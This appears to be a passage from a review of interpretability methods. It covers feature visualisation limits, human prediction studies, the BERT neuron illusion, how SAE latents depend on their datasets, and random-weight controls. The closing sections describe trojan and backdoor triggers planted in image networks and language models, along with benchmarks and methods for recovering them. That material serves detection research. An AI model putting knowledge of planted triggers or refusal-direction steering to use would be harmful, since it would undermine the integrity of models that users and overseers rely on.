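Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much the extremes of a unit could reveal in principle. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, written as d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They suppose that feature visualisation works perfectly and delivers

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

which are the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, and those two activations. A *decoder* D is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of f for every other input. It could be a formula, or a person looking at pictures.

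One decoder needs no insight at all, because it always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max. No activation is further from the midpoint than half the range, so the error never exceeds (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem is that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every unit f, there is a unit f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

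The proof rests on two simple functions. With one input x between 0 and 1, they can be

f₁(x) = 0 up to x = ½, then 2x − 1

f₂(x) = 2x up to x = ½, then 1

| x | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. A decoder gets the same four numbers for both, so it has to make the same prediction at x = ½, where one function is 0 and the other is 1. That prediction will be wrong by at least ½ for one of them. The argument doesn't depend on each function having a flat stretch, where it reaches one of its extremes at many points. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ each have a single lowest point at 0 and a single highest point at 1, and their values at ½ are about 0.001 and 0.999.

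Knowing that f is a neural network, or that it only rises or only falls, does not help. A decoder still cannot be guaranteed to tell whether the activation on a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that f is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards, lowers the unavoidable error from half the range to a quarter. Of the cases listed, only constant functions and straight lines in a single variable are always completely determined by their extremes.

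The theorem also covers networks that minimise their expected loss on some dataset, which makes it relevant to training history. The proof constructs a dataset for each function. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label of input x is 1 with probability f₁(x) in one dataset and f₂(x) in the other. A network that learned either dataset perfectly would compute the corresponding function. The two networks would have identical extremes, even though an input at ½ always has the label 0 in one dataset and 1 in the other.

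Suppose x is the share of a wheel that is visible in an image. A unit that computes f₁ starts to respond only when more than half of the wheel is visible, while a unit that computes f₂ is already fully active at half a wheel. The optimised picture shows a complete wheel in both cases. The training labels may have counted half-hidden wheels as wheels for one network and not for the other, and the picture doesn't show which. Conversely, someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

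The theorem is a worst-case result. A large error on a single input is enough to break a guarantee, so a decoder without one could still be right about a unit on nearly every photograph. Nobody knows how often training produces pairs like f₁ and f₂. Geirhos and colleagues argue that training could produce such simple functions, but they concede that the likelihood may depend on the training data, and they leave the question open. Researchers also tend to look at more than one maximum. Geirhos and colleagues correctly reply that two functions can share ten peaks and still differ close to them, but each additional image does rule out some candidate functions.

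### What people can predict from the pictures

Experiments with human participants give a better idea of the typical case. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a channel in Inception-V1, some that activated it very strongly and some very weakly. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range on ImageNet's validation set and one from the bottom, and chose the one they thought also activated the channel strongly.

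The main experiment had ten participants. With optimised reference images they chose correctly 82% of the time (± 4 points, or two standard errors), and without reference images they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With natural photographs they reached 92% (± 2) and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In another experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who did not. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs.

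These participants were decoders in the theorem's sense, and they did far better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues don't think this contradicts their theorem, which is consistent with a person being right about particular units and implies only that the same person would be wrong about other possible units with the same extremes. The task was also easier than the one in the theorem because it left out the middle of the activation range, where f₁ and f₂ differ. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs may have helped participants more than optimised images did because the network processes optimised images differently. That is plausible, but their check used class units, while the experiment used channels inside the network. Photographic references also had an advantage because the images participants judged were photographs too.

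A participant in that task could succeed by matching anything that tends to accompany the cause of the activation, such as a typical background. *Feature Visualization* had claimed that optimised images isolate the causes themselves. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square lay where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

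The researchers ran five versions of the task, with 50 crowdworkers in each. Without reference images, accuracy was 60% (± 3). Nine optimised images raised it to 67% (± 4). Ordinary photographs, partly blurred photographs, and a mixture of photographs and optimised images all gave between 66% and 67%. A participant who ignored the reference images and always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so careless participants do not explain the small gains.

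A fixed square may cover only part of what drives a unit, or cover other things as well, and results varied a good deal between units. Even so, the optimised images gave people no measurable advantage over photographs on the task where optimised images were supposed to help more. This weakens an early step in the interpretation of the dumbbell images. Inferring from an arm in the picture that the classifier relied on arms is the kind of prediction that participants got wrong about a third of the time.

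The theorem suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from their extremes, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this against data on how well people interpreted 84 Inception-V1 units. They started from photographs that strongly activated a unit, optimised them further, and measured the angle between the directions of successive steps. Units with smaller angles at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). However, the straightness of the whole path was unrelated to interpretability (0.02), and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

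### Building the picture from photographs

VITAL, the method that Görgün and colleagues propose, reduces the distribution shift by making the optimised image resemble photographs in the network's own activations. For a class unit, it starts from 50 random training photographs of the class. Each channel in the chosen layers returns a grid of activations for each photograph. VITAL sorts the values in each grid from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists over the 50 photographs. It then adjusts the new image to reduce

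L(x) = Σ over layers and channels of mean_i (z_(i)(x) − z̄_(i))²

where z_(i)(x) is the i-th lowest activation in a channel for the new image and z̄_(i) is the average over the photographs. Small penalties for noise complete the objective. Sorting discards the positions, so an ear can appear anywhere in the image. But an image covered in ears would have too many high values in the channels for ears, and L would rise.

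VITAL's images are much easier to recognise. The ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, named the right class for 67% of them, compared with 69% of real photographs and 7% of the standard method's images. In one study, 58 people rated VITAL's images as better matches for both class names and sample photographs. Another 42 people did a task like the one Zimmermann and colleagues designed. For units inside the network, they answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL's images and 87% with the standard method's. That comparison covered only nine such units. It also did not include photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether VITAL's images would have helped people more than the photographs they were made from.

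The improvement makes the images weaker evidence about the class unit. L contains no term for the class score, and in the ResNet-50 it matches only layers before the class units. Like a learned prior, VITAL could therefore add an arm that the "dumbbell" unit does not respond to, and it takes its material directly from photographs of the class.

Görgün and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, although they meant it as a test of robustness. They added photographs from outside the class to the reference set and made the images again.

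| Outside photographs added | Images that the ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class | Images that CLIP assigned to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The network under study stayed the same, so the change in the pictures came from the reference photographs. The ResNet-50's classifications barely changed. The falling CLIP scores do not prove that recognisable objects from the outside photographs appeared in the images, since mixing the references may just have made the images muddier. But alignment clearly imports information from the references. Another test used only photographs from outside the training set as references, and CLIP still recognised 62% of the results. An image can therefore look like a typical member of its class without being built from any photograph that the network learned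 from.

VITAL has a partial remedy for units inside the network. Photographs that activate a unit for animal faces, for example, often contain grass, and plain matching would copy the grass into the picture. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit, so that the grass counts for little. This brings the unit's own connections back into the calculation. They normally leave this step out for class units. Including it makes the image for "agaric", a mushroom, concentrate on the cap instead of showing the whole mushroom, which people recognise more easily. VITAL describes this as a trade-off between being understandable to people and being faithful to the model's reasoning.

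The layer-by-layer check might miss imported content. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a case where every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. An optimised image of a realistic cow on grass would pass the check, because the network would process it just like the photographs. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

Görgün and colleagues use their pictures to draw a conclusion about training. They found that the VITAL images for the three units that contributed most to the class "pineapple" showed groups of fruit. They call this a sign of overfitting and note that many of the training images show such groups. The classifier may well rely on other fruit to recognise pineapples, and the contribution estimates provide some evidence for this. But the pictures' resemblance to the training photographs adds little, because VITAL made the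 pictures by matching patches of training photographs that strongly activate the same units.

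## A BERT neuron whose top sentences change with the text searched

Searching through real inputs avoids the distortions of optimised images. Researchers who study language models mostly work this way, because a word can't be adjusted a little at a time as a pixel can. But the result depends on which text they search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) measured how much this choice matters for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

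They used four corpora, or collections of text: questions from the website Quora, question-and-answer pairs from a language benchmark, Wikipedia, and books. BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, and the team prepared the Wikipedia text the same way as BERT's training text, so the comparison includes text much like the training data as well as text from elsewhere.

### What annotators saw

For each neuron, the team took the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest activation, and annotators judged whether these sentences had a pattern in common. The annotators did the same for random directions. A random direction is a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer with weights w chosen at random, so its activation on a sentence x is

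a(x) = w · h(x)

where h(x) is the vector of activations for that sentence. As a control, the annotators also judged sentences picked at random.

Annotators reported a pattern 80% of the time for a sample of 25 neurons, 82% for random directions and 14% for random sentences. The low figure for random sentences shows that annotators were mostly not imagining the patterns, since sentences that strongly activate the same neuron do tend to be alike. But sentences that strongly activate the same random direction also tend to be alike, and there is no reason to think those directions are special. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore not evidence that BERT learned to use the neuron for that pattern.

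The patterns also changed with the corpus, although BERT's weights were the same in every search. Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Neuron 221, the paper's worked example, appears to encode one simple thing in one corpus and something else in another.

A count of tokens, which doesn't rely on human judgement, gave a similar result. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of units showed a trend towards particular tokens, but only 1.9% did so in all four corpora. If the trends in different corpora were unrelated, between 0.3% and 0.8% of units would show one in all four by chance. A small number of units therefore do seem to be consistent across corpora.

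### Why the theme changes

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute part of the illusion to annotators, who sometimes find patterns in unrelated sentences. The rest comes from how BERT arranges sentences and from the corpora.

Each sentence is a point in BERT's activation space, and sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together. A unit's top ten sentences are the points furthest out in one direction. These points are often close to each other, whatever the direction, so the sentences are often alike. This explains why the top sentences for random directions are as alike as those for neurons. Each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible sentences and so fills only part of the space, which is why the sentences furthest out in the same direction differ between corpora.

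For example, suppose a neuron's activation is m + d, where m measures how much a sentence has to do with music and d measures how much it has to do with dates.

| Sentence | m | d | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum question about learning the guitar | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Encyclopaedia entry on the date of a battle | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Passage in a novel about a piano lesson | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Someone will call this a music neuron after searching the forum, but a date neuron after searching the encyclopaedia. Merging the corpora doesn't help much, because sentences about battles would fill the top ten and leave out the guitar questions, even though those also activate the neuron strongly.

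The consequence for claims about training is easy to state. Let P be the probe data and write

T(a, P) = the ten inputs x in P with the largest a(x)

The training history affects T only through the function a. Replacing P with another corpus can completely change the theme of T without changing the training history, so the theme can't be a simple record of that history.

Searching the model's own training data guarantees that the model saw the top sentences, but they can still depend on which part of the data is searched. BERT's training data included Wikipedia and books, each a narrow sample of text. If a neuron's top sentences were about battles in Wikipedia and piano lessons in the books, both lists would come from the training data, and neither would be a better explanation of why the neuron exists. The researcher could search both sources together, but the top ten would then come mostly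 from whichever source contained the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly, and those need not be the ones that shaped it.

### What lies below the top ten

The top ten sentences make up 0.01% of a corpus of 100,000. Some units respond to a property that changes gradually along their whole range, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call a global direction, and a top-ten list can miss it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of the sentences in the lowest tenth of a unit's range are in the past tense, and that this share rises steadily to 80% in the highest tenth. The ten most extreme sentences might still all be football headlines in the present tense. A reader would conclude that the unit detects football, although across the other 99,990 sentences its activation is much more closely related to tense than to football.

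Outliers make this worse. In the Quora corpus, 1% of sentences account for 48% of the top activations, so the same few odd sentences recur in the lists for different units. If those sentences share a topic, many units will seem to detect it.

A researcher who keeps only the extreme examples loses the main advantage of dataset examples over optimised images. A sample from the middle of the neuron's activation range would have revealed the trend in tense and shown whether the neuron also responds weakly to other things. Ordinary examples matter for training too, because each weight update depends on how the network handles them as well as the extreme ones.

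### Three datasets behind one latent

BERT's neurons respond to mixtures of things, which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate. SAE latents might therefore keep the same theme whichever corpus is searched. Even if they do, they complicate questions about how training data shaped BERT, because the SAE has training data of its own.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, has a page for each latent of many SAEs. One of them describes latent 5621 in layer 12 of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model that has been tuned to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanation on the page, according to which the latent responds to "mentions of cultural artifacts or events that are called into question" for authenticity or accuracy. A visitor could easily conclude that Gemma read a good deal about forgeries. Three datasets could be behind that impression:

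| Dataset | What it influences | Entry on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's training data | What Gemma's activations respond to | No entry |
| The SAE's training data | Which directions become latents | OpenWebText |
| The displayed text | Which examples a visitor sees | FineWeb, 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens |

OpenWebText and FineWeb are public collections of web pages, and either may differ a lot from Gemma's training data. If FineWeb contained no articles about forgeries, the visitor would see other examples and perhaps a different theme, as with BERT. The SAE might never have developed a latent for such articles if OpenWebText had contained none, even if Gemma could recognise them.

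The page also shows that the latent is active on 0.421% of tokens. At that rate, it would be active on about 13,000 of the roughly 3.1 million tokens in the displayed text, and a few dozen top excerpts leave out nearly all of those.

### Changing only the SAE's training text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) directly tested the influence of an SAE's training data. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, a large collection of mostly non-conversational text, and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were identical. They even formatted the Pile excerpts as user messages.

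Each SAE reproduced the model's activations better on its own kind of text, as measured by the share of their variation that it explained:

| SAE's training text | Variation explained on chats | Variation explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| LmSys chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

These differences are modest, but overall scores like these can hide the loss of a particular concept. The team therefore looked for one that they already knew the model represents, which was whether it is about to refuse a harmful request. Using 64 pairs of instructions, they calculated a "refusal direction":

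r = average h(harmful instructions) − average h(harmless instructions)

They then tried to rebuild r from a small number of latents. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do this better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The chat latents were also more useful for steering the model's refusals.

To interpret the latents, the team searched about 4 million tokens of chats for both SAEs, so the choice of text can't explain why the latents differed. The most important latent in the chat SAE was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the Pile SAE, the most important latent was often active at the end of an assistant's reply, and the second most important was often active on line breaks in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE did have a latent related to harm, but it responded to words such as "bomb" rather than to the point where the model would refuse.

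Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to devote one of its limited latents to them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) supports this idea with an experiment on artificial activations, built from 3,200 known directions, some far more frequent than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE tested recovered only 7% to 9% of these directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. An SAE's latents therefore depend partly on what was common in its own training text.

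Kissane and colleagues also trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, the model before its chat tuning. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. This comparison matters more for claims about training history. If a researcher studied the base model with a Pile SAE and the chat model with a chat SAE, and found a clear refusal latent only in the chat model, they would naturally credit chat tuning, but the SAEs' training text could have produced much of the difference.

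The same post mentions an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers added extra text about bioweapons to an SAE's training data and got more latents on that subject. The model's weights had not changed, so the extra latents provide no new information about the model's own training data.

Kissane's team studied one small model and trained only one SAE per dataset, so chance in the SAE's training may explain some of the difference. However, Paulo and Belrose found that the older type of SAE that Kissane's team used varies less between seeds than newer types. The gap between one latent and 32 is also large. The main result is probably right, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

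Latents that seem to have a clear meaning also transfer unreliably between kinds of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich et al., 2025) examined latents related to whether a question is answerable and found that how well they worked on other datasets varied. To bring the SAE's training text closer to what the model knows, *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trained SAEs on text that the model itself generated. The resulting latents were more consistent across seeds than latents from instruction datasets, but less consistent than those from web text. Generated text reflects the model's training data only indirectly, so this method narrows the gap between the SAE's training text and the model's training data without closing it.

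### Latents from models with random weights

A latent might also owe its theme to the text alone, with no contribution from the model's training. Heap and colleagues tested this with the random-weight models mentioned in the first section. Their models, from the Pythia family, had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and they compared five conditions:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
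- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the average and spread of each group of weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of embeddings, so that a word had a different vector each time it occurred

They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text in each condition and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of the latents, then used them to judge whether the marked tokens in an excerpt were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a randomly chosen correctly marked excerpt above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

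The scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to the control's scores. The pattern held across model sizes, and repeating some of the experiments with ten times as much SAE training text gave similar results.

Unlike the scores, the examples show that some latents respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. In layer 20 of a fully randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent was active on the token "Stark" in excerpts about the Starkville orchestra, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Llama's explanation was nevertheless about people or entities that have authority over something. In a model from before its first training step, another latent responded to "trainers", whether the word referred to tennis coaches or shoes.

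Random weights can produce such latents because a given token always enters the model as the same vector. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few ingredients from a long list, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and each column of D is the vector for one ingredient. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The vectors have changed but z has not, so the output still combines only a few vectors, and an SAE can find them. Real networks also contain steps other than plain multiplication. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks may make their inputs look sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

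The trained models did differ in one respect. To measure how far a latent depends on single tokens, the team calculated

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. H is 0 if a single token accounts for everything and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In random models, latents with a high H tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained models had latents that were spread over many tokens and still matched their explanations well, which is what one would expect from a latent for an idea.

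Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and randomised models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported that latents from a transformer with randomised weights were much less interpretable than those from the trained one. The results need not conflict, since the studies used different models and ways of scoring. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models.

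Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and put the randomness in the SAE instead. They restricted parts of the SAE to random or near-random values, for example by keeping each latent's direction close to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well when used to edit the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The restriction still left room to learn, because a direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. It could therefore reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with almost any other direction, and the SAE could still learn when each latent should be active. Even so, it is hard to treat a good score as evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts when a restricted SAE does nearly as well.

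### What these checks can rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares findings like these to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper recommends also running an interpretability method on a randomised network. It describes other comparisons that answer different questions, such as randomising only one block of the network or using a partly trained copy. It calls passing such a test "a low bar".

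Comparing a trained model with a random-weight version can rule out the possibility that the text, the architecture and the SAE alone produced a latent. If the latent's behaviour appears only in the trained model, training contributed to it. But the comparison removes the effect of all the training data at once, so it can't show which data mattered. Partly trained copies could show roughly when the behaviour appeared, but they may not show which text caused it, because each stage of training usually includes many kinds of text.

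Searching several corpora rules out the possibility that the theme comes from the peculiarities of one collection, but only if the corpora are very different and the researcher looks at moderate activations as well as the highest ones. A neuron's top sentences could share a theme across four collections of news articles but not in novels or computer code. For SAE latents, training a second SAE on other text also helps, because it shows whether the latent depends on the first SAE's training data.

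Suppose Gemma's latent 5621 passed all of these tests: it responded to doubts about authenticity in news, novels and chats, a similar latent appeared in an SAE trained on other text, and nothing like it appeared in a randomised Gemma. One could then say with some confidence that training taught Gemma to represent such doubts. But the top excerpts would look the same whether Gemma had learned this from film reviews, court reports, arguments on online forums or articles about forged paintings.

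## Implanted trojans: testing pictures against a known cause in the data

There is no record of which documents gave rise to a latent such as Gemma's 5621, so nobody can check a guess about its history. A trojan allows such a check because its cause is known. It is a link between a trigger, such as a sticker, and a false label. A network learns this link when someone alters or relabels some of its training images. That person can then test whether other people can identify the trigger from pictures made from the trained network.

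Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this idea in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Their network is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with twelve trojans of three kinds:

| Kind of trigger | Triggers and the false labels they produce | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small image pasted into the photograph | smiley emoji (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star (orangutan), strawberry (goose) | 92–98% |
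| Style: the whole photograph redrawn in the style of another image | jaguar (vizsla, a dog), elephant skin (ice cream), jellybeans (ruler), wood grain (capuchin monkey) | 82–100% |
| Natural feature: an object already in the photograph | fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (mobile phone), donut (spoonbill) | 31–43% |

Four of the patch and style triggers work only on one class of photograph. The green star, for example, makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but it should have no effect on other objects.

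The trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test could easily miss them. A search for maximally activating examples would also miss them unless the photographs it searched contained the triggers. Optimisation doesn't need photographs that contain the triggers, so Casper and colleagues tested methods that synthesise images.

### Nine methods and a thousand judges

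Four of the nine methods are versions of feature visualisation. Two optimise an image for the output unit of the false label, and the other two optimise for the ten units in the previous layer that raise that output the most. In each pair, one version builds the image from waves of different frequencies (Fourier), and the other uses a small network that computes a colour for each position (CPPN).

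The other five methods insert something into existing photographs. In simplified form, the altered photograph is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

where x is the original photograph, t is the inserted pattern and m is a mask that determines where the pattern covers the photograph. The program looks for a t that makes the network give the false label to many different photographs.

- TABOR adjusts the mask as well as the pattern and penalises large patterns.
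- Adversarial patch adjusts the pixels of a patch.
- RFLA-Perturb makes the patch with an image generator and adjusts the generator's internal activations.
- RFLA-Gen retrains the generator, which can then produce many different patches.
- SNAFUE starts from patches made with a generator and searches 265,457 real images for ones that produce similar activations in the network.

A thousand online workers judged the results, a hundred for each of the nine methods and another hundred for all nine together. For each question, workers saw ten images made for one trojan and chose which of eight options they resembled. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

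| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, internal units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, output unit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, internal units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, output unit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
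| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The columns for the three kinds are averages of four trojans each. The standard error for a single trojan is at most 5 points.

The Fourier version comes from *Feature Visualization*, and it did no better than guessing. Changing only how the program builds the image raised the score for the output unit from 12% to 37%. The network and its training history were the same, so the method strongly affected whether a picture revealed anything about that history. The tests used standard code, and some runs for internal units failed, returning plain grey images, so better settings might have helped.

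Pictures of internal units were no more useful than pictures of the output unit, and with CPPN they were clearly worse. Casper and colleagues think the network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that pictures of single units add distracting features. This makes it seem less likely that a training image can be traced from one internal unit, even when the image strongly affected the network.

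### The fork and the wood grain

The fork is one of the clearest successes. After seeing RFLA-Perturb's images for "cicada", 98% of people picked the fork from a list that also included a car, an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl, a laptop, a tap and a stapler. The figure was 90% for Adversarial patch and 83% for CPPN images of the output unit. These methods differ a good deal, so their agreement is better evidence than any one result. However, only 1% chose the fork after seeing images from RFLA-Gen, which is closely related to RFLA-Perturb, so a researcher who had used only RFLA-Gen would have had no reason to suspect a fork.

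The wood grain gave the opposite result. It makes the network label a ladle as a capuchin monkey 82% of the time, but only 26% of people chose it after seeing the best method's images. When people saw images from all nine methods together, 7% chose it. Nobody chose it after seeing either set of CPPN images, although about one in eight would have by guessing. Those images must have looked more like some of the wrong options.

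Feature visualisation was at a particular disadvantage here because it starts without a photograph and the trigger works only on ladles. That can't be the whole explanation, because the jaguar and elephant skin styles work on any photograph, yet only 12% and 4% of people, respectively, identified them using the nine methods together.

Another possible reason is that five of the methods look for one pattern t that works when inserted into many photographs, as in the formula above, while style transfer changes each photograph differently, depending on what is in it. No single pattern can reproduce that change, so at best t might be a sample of the texture. TABOR was designed for triggers that occupy one place, so for styles Casper and colleagues had to let its pattern cover the whole image. People may also find a texture harder to recognise than an object.

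TABOR scored best on style trojans, but even that may be due to chance. Its images look essentially like noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the other options.

People identified the styles much less often than the natural features, even though the styles work far more reliably as triggers. A trigger's absence from a picture is therefore weak evidence that the training data didn't contain that trigger.

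Combining methods helped because each one is biased towards certain kinds of image. Methods with a generator tend to produce recognisable objects, which suits a sandwich better than a green star. Six methods have the highest score for at least one trojan. If people had seen only the best method's images for each trojan, the average score would have been 72%, though this is an overestimate because it takes the highest of nine noisy scores each time. In practice, people had to decide which images to trust, and the combination scored 49%. Its lead over RFLA-Perturb was not statistically significant.

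### Guessing secret triggers in 2024

The network also contained four natural-feature trojans whose triggers the authors kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited other researchers to find these triggers and to beat the 49% record on the original twelve trojans, and report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants knew the false labels for the secret triggers but had no list of possible triggers to choose from.

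| False label | Secret trigger | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon | wooden spoon |
| Drum | Carrot | barrel | carrot | basket | carrot | carrot |
| Coho salmon | Chair | white dog | chair | chair | chair | chair |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | boxing gloves | Christmas tree | potted plant | potted plant | flowerpot |

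Fifteen of the twenty guesses were right, which is unlikely to be luck. Yun and colleagues' RFLA-Gen2 also set the new record on the original task. Style trojans remained difficult, and the competition report does not establish whether the methods or the human judges were at fault.

The two entries that found all four secret triggers, RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, both compared the altered network with a normal ImageNet network. TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. For each word w, it estimates a direction v_w in the network's activation space and calculates how much the class score s changes along that direction. It then ranks words by

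v_w · ∇s_altered − v_w · ∇s_normal

A word such as "carrot" ranks high for "drum" if the carrot direction raises the drum score more in the altered network than in the normal one. RFLA-Gen2 uses the normal network to find classes that only the altered network confuses.

This comparison is much closer to a retraining test than to interpreting a picture, because the two networks learned from different data. Researchers studying a published network usually don't have a version trained without the images in question.

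The other entries show why a comparison is useful. Prototype Generation found that maximising the class score tended to hide trojans behind the ordinary features of the class. It switched to another objective, but its images still had this problem to some extent. FEUD penalises images that resemble the class. That makes sense when one knows that the data contain a planted trigger, but in an ordinary network it would discard much of what the network learned from the training photographs.

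### Noticing that the data changed

A simpler task is to notice that a network's training was unusual, without naming the cause. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *Auditing Visualizations* with 24 ResNet-50 networks that had known changes to their training, and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seeds. One of the methods they tested was the caricature, an image optimised to exaggerate a layer's response to a photograph. They scored each altered network by

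A = average distance from its image to the normal networks' images / average distance among the normal networks' images

They averaged this score over 50 ordinary photographs, and counted a network as detected if it scored higher than every normal network.

Caricatures detected all six networks with a backdoor (another name for a trojan). They detected only one of the four networks trained on photographs with the class number printed in a corner, and none of the three trained without one class of photograph. Caricatures for most layers were also poor at identifying which photographs triggered the backdoor, although those for the last layer tested did fairly well. So the images often differed from normal ones without showing what had changed in the data.

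### Recovery tests from 2025 and 2026

A pattern can activate a trojan without being the trigger that someone planted, a distinction the multiple-choice task mostly hides. In recent security research, *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) therefore treats finding a working trigger and finding the original as separate problems. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that recovered triggers often looked little like the originals, even when a method had identified the right class.

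Newer methods also struggle when they aren't given the false label. *InverTune* (2025) claims that its method, designed for networks that match images with text, can reconstruct triggers that affect the whole image. The method must first identify which class the trigger produces. *GARD* (2026) tested this step on a network with a trigger for "banana". When the trigger was a local patch, InverTune correctly picked "banana", which made up 76% of the predictions. When the trigger affected the whole image, InverTune picked "screen", which made up 73% of the predictions, although the trigger itself worked 94% of the time.

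For language models, *CSO-LLM* (2026) found that most of the methods it compared were worse at recovering the phrase "Tell me seriously" than at recovering a one-token trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looked for triggers in a model's weights. As a control, its training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared part of the trigger but still had honest answers. A method that only detected which phrases were in the data would pick the decoys too. In one test, against attackers who tried to hide the trigger's traces, the simpler of two versions recovered eight of the twelve triggers and the better one recovered all twelve.

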